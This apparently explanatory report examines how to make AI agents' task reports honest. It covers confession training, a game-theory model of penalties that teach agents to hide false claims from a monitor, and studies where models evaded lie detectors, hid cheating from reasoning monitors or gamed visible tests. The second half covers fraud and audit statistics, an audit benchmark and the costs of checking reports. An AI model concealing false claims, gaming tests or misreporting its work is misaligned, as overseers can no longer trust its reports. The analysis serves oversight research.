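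Nobody tested a GPT-5.6 model without the training, so this doesn't prove that the training failed. The training also rewarded agents for admitting that a task was impossible, whereas in the reviews they could have read every file. They may have learned to report a broken tool without learning to report that they had stopped early.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem, because so much of a model's training rewards work that looks complete. They also point out that a grader often gives one score for a whole attempt. If the attempt scores well, training can reinforce everything in it, including a false sentence in the report. Showing the grader the full transcript would help it notice that sentence, but wouldn't by itself give the sentence a separate score.

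OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, gives a model a separate reward for confessing honestly after its answer and leaves the reward for the answer unchanged (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026, *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*). A model that has already been rewarded for a false answer therefore gains nothing by lying about it afterwards, so even a small chance of detection should make confessing the better choice.

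The weakness of confession training is that a false answer keeps its reward even if the model confesses. The user gets a second, more honest message, but the training adds no direct incentive to make the first one true. If developers deducted points for what models confessed, training would again reward lying in the confession.

### Training that never reaches honesty

A model may not learn to report honestly even if honesty earns the highest reward. Casheekar and Tangirala studied teams of simulated agents that share a reward for completed tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can report the task to stop it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

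Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 point, and their expected fines for silence add up to 1.5 points. If all four stay silent, the team averages −0.5. If all four report, it averages 0, so reporting is better. But suppose the four share one policy, and each independently stays silent with probability s. The team's average is then

s⁴ − 1.5s

When s falls from 1 to 0.9, the average drops from −0.5 to about −0.69, because a single report loses the reward while the silent agents still face fines. Training changes behaviour in small steps that raise this average, so it pushes the team back to silence. It moves the team towards reporting only if s is already below about 0.72.

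Casheekar and Tangirala then trained small neural networks that had already learned to be silent. They wanted the team to complete fewer than 1 percent of unsafe tasks and at least 90 percent of legitimate ones. When one network controlled every agent and the agents acted independently, none of 48 runs reached this goal, but all 48 did when the agents acted on a single shared decision. With the same audit budget, only 9 of 48 runs reached it when the witnesses of each task had separate networks.

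These were simple one-step games, very different from the training of a language model. An agent that files its own reports could get stuck simply because it never admits failure during training, which leaves the developer no admission to reward.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

Penalties in training may teach a model to evade a monitor, just as they may teach it to evade a statistical screen. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares this to antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria, and describes mathematically when penalties have this effect.

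Suppose a false claim costs the agent k to make and a further c to conceal. The monitor catches open false claims with probability d₁ and concealed ones with probability d₂. If the developer withholds the 1-point reward whenever the monitor catches a false claim, the payoffs are:

open false claim: 1 − d₁ − k

concealed false claim: 1 − d₂ − c − k

An agent does better by concealing a false claim than by making it openly when d₁ − d₂ is greater than c. The table uses invented values for an impossible task: the monitor catches 90 percent of open false claims and 30 percent of concealed ones, k is 0.02, and c is 0.05.

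| Action | No penalty | Reward withheld if caught | Same, plus 0.70 for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open false claim | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Concealed false claim | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Honest admission | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the agent does best by making an open false claim. Withholding the reward makes concealment the best choice, and honesty would be best only if the monitor caught more than 93 percent of concealed claims. A fine of more than 2.1 points on top of the lost reward would also make honesty best, but a developer would need to know the 30 percent figure to calculate that threshold, and could not learn that figure from the monitor's own results.

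Those results could be mistaken for a drop in lying, because the monitor flags fewer tasks even though the agent lies as often as before. If a fifth of all tasks are impossible and the agent lies about every one, the share of tasks flagged falls from 18 to 6 percent as the agent learns to conceal its lies. Hochberg therefore recommends a second monitor that plays no part in training. If it catches 80 percent of the concealed lies, it still flags 16 percent of tasks, and the gap between the two monitors' rates reveals the problem. The gap would disappear if whatever fooled the first monitor also fooled the second.

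In the last column, honesty is the better strategy because admitting failure earns more points than concealing it. The agent might then call solvable tasks impossible. To prevent this when honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.65 points after subtracting the effort, the developer must check more than about 7 percent of these admissions and give no points for false ones. The timing of the reward can matter too. In some of Hochberg's simulations, honest admissions failed to spread when the reward for them was introduced at the same time as the penalty, but rewarding them from the start of training nearly always prevented this.

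Nobody has tested Hochberg's formulas on the training of a language model, but related experiments partly support the argument. In one that Hochberg summarises, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave penalised models whenever a lie detector flagged a response. The models learned to evade a less accurate detector and deceived in more than 85 percent of responses, but they answered honestly when the detector was more accurate or when training kept them closer to the original model. In another experiment, a model was punished when its written reasoning showed that it was cheating. It kept cheating but eventually stopped revealing its intent.

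Other results support penalties. Hochberg reanalysed runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study that rewarded models for passing a programming test they could see and penalised them when a detector found signs of deception in their activations. A model that passes the visible test much more often than the full set of tests may be writing code only to pass the visible one.

| Size of penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points |
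|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Larger penalties were associated with fewer large gaps, so they did more than hide the problem. But the detector's suspicion score was a poor guide to which models had improved. Of the 119 runs with a low score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

Together, these results suggest that penalties can work when detection is accurate, but that a fall in detections is weak evidence that they have worked. OpenAI has responded by separating grading from monitoring. It is expanding the graders that score its models so that they consider how an agent did a task and reward it for correctly identifying a broken task. Attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors keep their reward, because penalising them might teach models to evade the monitors. As a result, training may continue to reward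 misbehaviour that OpenAI has already found, unless the graders also catch it.

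## What audits catch in practice and what checking costs at scale

Penalties and rewards can make reports more honest only if somebody catches enough of the false ones. Auditors discover few of the company frauds that come to light, and most frauds at large companies probably go undetected.

### Who finds fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, of people using their jobs to enrich themselves at their organisation's expense. The table shows the main ways these frauds were discovered. Internal auditors, unlike external ones, are employees of the organisation they check.

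| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Examination of documents | 5% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

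More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers.

The 2 percent figure is a slightly unfair measure of external auditors, who look for misstatements large enough to matter to shareholders. The median fraud in the survey cost $104,000, which is negligible in a large company's accounts. Only 6 percent of cases involved fraud in the financial statements, but those had a median cost of $1 million and typically lasted 24 months.

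The survey includes only frauds that someone detected and an examiner investigated. The 43 percent is therefore a share of detected frauds, not the chance that a tip will expose any given fraud. The typical duration of 12 months also leaves out frauds that are still undetected.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. There too, detection depended less on auditors, investors and the SEC than on a mix of employees, journalists and industry regulators. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

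A company that relies on agents may receive fewer tips. When an employee invents sales, colleagues may notice that no goods have left the warehouse, but an agent that works alone has no colleagues. The people most likely to notice its false report are those who use the work, and they may not find the problem for months.

### How much stays hidden

Undetected fraud is hard to measure because, as Luigi Zingales told Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". To estimate it, researchers need a group of companies in which nearly all the fraud came out, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen provided one.

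Andersen was one of the five largest audit firms and had audited Enron, the energy company whose fraud became public in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look for similar fraud. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies. Nobody had foreseen the collapse, so the companies could not have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

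Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If the two groups were equally dishonest, and if all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients came out, then

share normally detected = rate found at other companies / rate found at former Andersen clients

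One of their measures was restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published, excluding those that fixed clerical errors. The published figures imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had a restatement, compared with 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9 percent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny found about a third of the violations.

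The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases that the SEC pursued. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that 3.4 percent by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud, including fraud that never came to light.

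The researchers found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with. The clients looked no worse on eight measures from 1998 to 2000, and from 2004 to 2006 the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance. If some fraud at Andersen's clients stayed hidden even after the collapse, the share normally detected is below a third.

The estimate could also be too low because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that a reasonable auditor would have considered unnecessary, which would make ordinary scrutiny look worse than it was. The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed comes from only 21 cases. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, since these cases usually settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

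### How often auditors have too little evidence

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, also inspects auditors' work. Its most serious type of finding, according to its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), is that a firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The table shows the share of inspected audits with such a finding, from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

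| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These four combined (the Big Four) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in three of Deloitte's 64 audits, including one in which the firm had tested too small a sample of sales, but they did not classify any of the three audit opinions as incorrect.

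The rates also don't describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones and review only parts of them. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they inspected, 48 were picked for risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48, but 12 random picks are too few to rule out a deficiency rate as high as 22 percent. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 15 percent of the Deloitte audits they had picked for risk and 7 percent of the others. This suggests that choosing by risk helps inspectors find deficient audits, though the 7 percent represents only three deficient audits.

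George Kramer, a former lawyer at the regulator, doubts that better auditing explains the whole improvement. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate down to about 17 percent in 2025, but the actual rate was 8 percent. The SEC had recently cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The regulator published no study to explain the improvement. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

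Kramer admits that the case for a more lenient regulator is speculative. The Big Four's rate was also only 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters, so 8 percent is less unusual than the 2023 and 2024 figures make it look. But audits have not improved everywhere. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that international regulators found problems in slightly more audits of listed companies in their 2025 survey than the year before. The US regulator faulted 66 percent of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

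### Fraud that audits prevent

Auditors can reply that their main achievement is deterring fraud. Suppose 20 companies would commit fraud if nobody audited them. Audits deter 15 of them, auditors catch one of the other five, and tips expose two. A survey of detected fraud would count one case caught by auditors and two exposed by tips, even though audits stopped 16 of the 20 frauds.

Some evidence supports this reply. In Olken's Indonesian villages, the prospect of an audit reduced missing spending before most of the audits had taken place. ACFE found that organisations with surprise audits, management reviews or active data monitoring lost roughly half as much as those without, though well-run organisations may both adopt such controls and suffer less fraud for other reasons.

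Fraud prevention can be worth its cost even if it stops only a small share of frauds. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys about 1.6 percent of the value of American listed companies each year. On that basis, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would pay for itself if it prevented about one fraud in ten.

The comparison can't show whether audits deter fraud, because it includes only misconduct that began before anyone expected extra scrutiny. Detection counts may be a fairer measure of checks on AI agents than of audits, since it is less certain that agents behave differently when they expect to be checked.

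### Knowing the rate or clearing each report

The cost of checking at scale depends on whether the company wants to estimate what share of its reports are false or find out whether each one is true. Checking 300 random reports costs $9,000 and estimates the share about as precisely for a million reports as for 10,000.

The company can clear an individual report only by checking it. At $30 a check, checking every report costs $300,000 for 10,000 reports and $30 million for a million. Checking a million would occupy about 3,100 people full time.

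Even estimating the rate becomes more expensive if the company wants a separate figure for each kind of work. With 20 kinds of task, it needs 300 checks for each to get equally precise rates, or $180,000 in total. The cost therefore depends more on how varied the work is than on how much of it there is. A new version of the model may require another round of checks.

### Testing every transaction

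Auditors began to sample because people could not read every document. Software can now examine every entry in a company's books. According to Alkan (2026), EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of bookkeeping records a year, and AI agents took over part of this work in April 2026. KPMG also says it is moving from samples to entire data sets.

Checking every transaction removes the risk that a sample will miss the important ones. Suppose a company records a million sales, of which 20 are invented. A random sample of 300 has only about a 0.6 percent chance of including any of the 20. A program that looks for a delivery note for every sale will flag all 20 if their notes are missing. Checking everything also avoids mistakes in choosing a sample. Thomson Reuters reports that sampling was among the areas where international regulators most often found problems in 2025.

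But if someone forges 20 delivery notes, the invented sales will pass, just as the false records at McKesson & Robbins did. If the company leaves a sale out of its records, the program has nothing to match. The British regulator, the FRC, similarly warns in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that an AI tool that works properly can still produce a deficient result if its information is misleading, wrong or incomplete. American inspectors often find that auditors haven't checked their information well enough. Ho and Flook list inadequate testing of the data or reports behind an audit test among the most common serious deficiencies at both Grant Thornton and BDO.

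A complete test can also produce more exceptions than anyone has time to investigate. If 0.5 percent of the million sales fail to match because of typing errors and late paperwork, the auditor has 5,000 exceptions. At ten minutes each, investigating them all would take more than 800 hours, and investigating only some of them would mean sampling again.

Agents' reports are harder to test this way because they are written in prose, while ledger entries share a fixed format. The company could require each agent to add a short form that lists the records it changed, the tests it ran and the requests it left undone. A program could then compare every form with the harness's record. This would catch an agent that claimed to have run a test when it hadn't, but not one that ran a worthless test.

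### How well agents do audit work

If people can't review every report, agents might do some of the checking. *FinancialAuditBench*, published in September 2026, measured how well agents do the work of junior auditors. The researchers created records for six invented companies, with an average of 179 files each. In each of 45 tasks, an agent had to fill in a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. Each of 11 models tried every task eight times. An attempt passed only if it met all the criteria for its task, which averaged about ten.

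| Model | Passed | Average share of criteria met | Cost per attempt | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 96% | $3.30 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 95% | $6.49 | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 91% | $2.96 | 8 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 88% | $0.14 | 16 minutes |

Auditors estimated that the same tasks would take them two to twelve hours, not counting review by a senior colleague. The agents were much faster, but even the best one made at least one mistake in about three of every ten attempts. The criteria covered only selected parts of each workpaper, so the agents may have made other errors.

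Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44 percent of the tasks. With an independent 69 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight on only about 5 percent. It evidently did some tasks reliably and kept failing others, so running the same agent again is a poor way to catch its mistakes.

Two of the common mistakes would be serious in an agent that checks other agents. Some agents compared the amounts customers owed with a list of receipts prepared by the client, when a bank statement was available. Others lacked the information for a required test but filled in the workpaper with whatever they had, instead of saying they could not do the test. For example, one agent used transactions from the year itself to test for events after the year's end. An agent that does this while checking a report is also giving a false account of its own work.

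Agents were also useful as reviewers, within limits. When Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed and corrected 45 completed workpapers, the number that met every criterion rose from 13 to 28. The other 17 still had errors, and some workpapers got worse across the ten models tested. A person would still have to check the reviewer's work, and the researchers found that the agents' wordy and fragmented notes made this harder.

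A checker's accuracy also depends on the software around the model. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 67 cases in *Herculean* that required checking figures in company filings. With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 16 to 47 percent depending on the agent software. A model's good score in other software may not carry over, so a company has to test the complete checker it plans to use.

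### What each kind of check costs

The table compares the main kinds of check for the invented company. The costs are rough assumptions.

| Check | Cost per report | Reports it can cover | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state query | $0.05, plus $240 to write each query | Frequent tasks whose result a program can look up | Damage outside the query, or a broken rule on the way to the right result |
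| Matching the report with the harness's record | $0.05 | Any report that makes specific claims about actions | A real action that didn't achieve what the user wanted |
| AI judge | $0.10 for a quick screen, several dollars for a thorough review | All | Mistakes it shares with the agent |
| Outside confirmation | A few cents by automatic link, or about $10 and several days by letter | Work that affects an outsider, such as a payment | A confirmed action that was the wrong one to take |
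| Re-performance | $10 for a single decision, $200 or more for a whole task | Nearly all, but too expensive for more than a sample | Faulty instructions, or a mistake that both attempts make |

The $240 pays for four hours of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If a query can replace a $30 check, it pays for itself after eight reports, so it is worth writing for refunds but not for a one-time task. For unusual work, the company has to rely more on AI judges and people, even though it has the least experience of what goes wrong there.

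### A mixed design for 10,000 reports

The company can screen every report cheaply and fully check only a few. Suppose 400 of its 10,000 monthly reports are false. The earlier screen, which catches 80 percent of false reports and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones, would flag 320 false reports and 960 true ones.

| Step | Reports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen every report at $0.10 | 10,000 | $1,000 |
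| Fully check a random sample at $30 | 300 | $9,000 |
| Fully check every flagged report at $30 | 1,280 | $38,400 |
| Total | | $48,400 |

This is about a sixth of the $300,000 it would cost to check everything. The company finds at least 320 false reports, so if each discovery saves it $200, it recovers more than it spends.

The company needs the random sample to estimate how many false reports the screen missed, because it would find the same 320 among the flagged reports whether the screen had missed 8 others or 800. About 12 of the 300 random checks, or 4 percent, should turn up a false report, which suggests that there are about 400 in the whole batch. The screen caught 320 of them, so it missed about 80.

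Dyck and colleagues used the same reasoning for Andersen's clients. Flagged false reports make up 3.2 percent of the batch, and full checks find that 4 percent of reports are false, so the screen's catch rate is 3.2 / 4, or 80 percent. Unlike the researchers, the company can choose at random which reports get the extra scrutiny, so it doesn't have to assume that they resemble the rest. But if the full checks also miss some false reports, the true catch rate is below 80 percent.

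A sample of 300 reports gives only a rough estimate of how many false reports the screen missed. It would contain two or three of the 80 missed reports on average, and in about one month in eleven it would contain none. The company already checks every flagged report, so it could improve the estimate by drawing all 300 from the 8,720 unflagged ones. One month's estimate would still typically be off by about 48 reports. Averaging the estimates over a year would typically reduce the error to about 14, provided the agents and the screen did not change.

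To find the remaining false reports, the company would have to spend $252,600 checking another 8,420 reports. That is about $3,300 for each false report found, far too much for tasks that average $200.

The mixed design is cheaper than checking everything, but its cost still rises almost in step with the number of reports.

| Reports a month | Random sample only | Mixed design | Check every report |
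|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $9,000 | $48,400 | $300,000 |
| 100,000 | $9,000 | $403,000 | $3 million |
| 1,000,000 | $9,000 | $3.9 million | $30 million |

At a million reports, the mixed design needs about 400 people, nearly all of them checking flagged reports. The company could have an agent review these first. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $3.30 per workpaper. At that rate, reviewing the original 1,280 flagged reports would cost about $4,200 instead of $38,400. But the agent would clear some false reports by mistake, so people would have to check a random sample of the reports it cleared.

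Reducing false alarms also saves money. If matching reports against the harness's record cut false alarms from 10 to 2 percent without missing any more false reports, the company would have 512 flagged reports to check each month instead of 1,280, and its total cost would fall to about $26,000. However, even a screen with no false alarms would flag 32,000 false reports in a batch of a million, and checking those would cost $960,000. To reduce that cost without missing more false reports, the company needs agents that file fewer of them.
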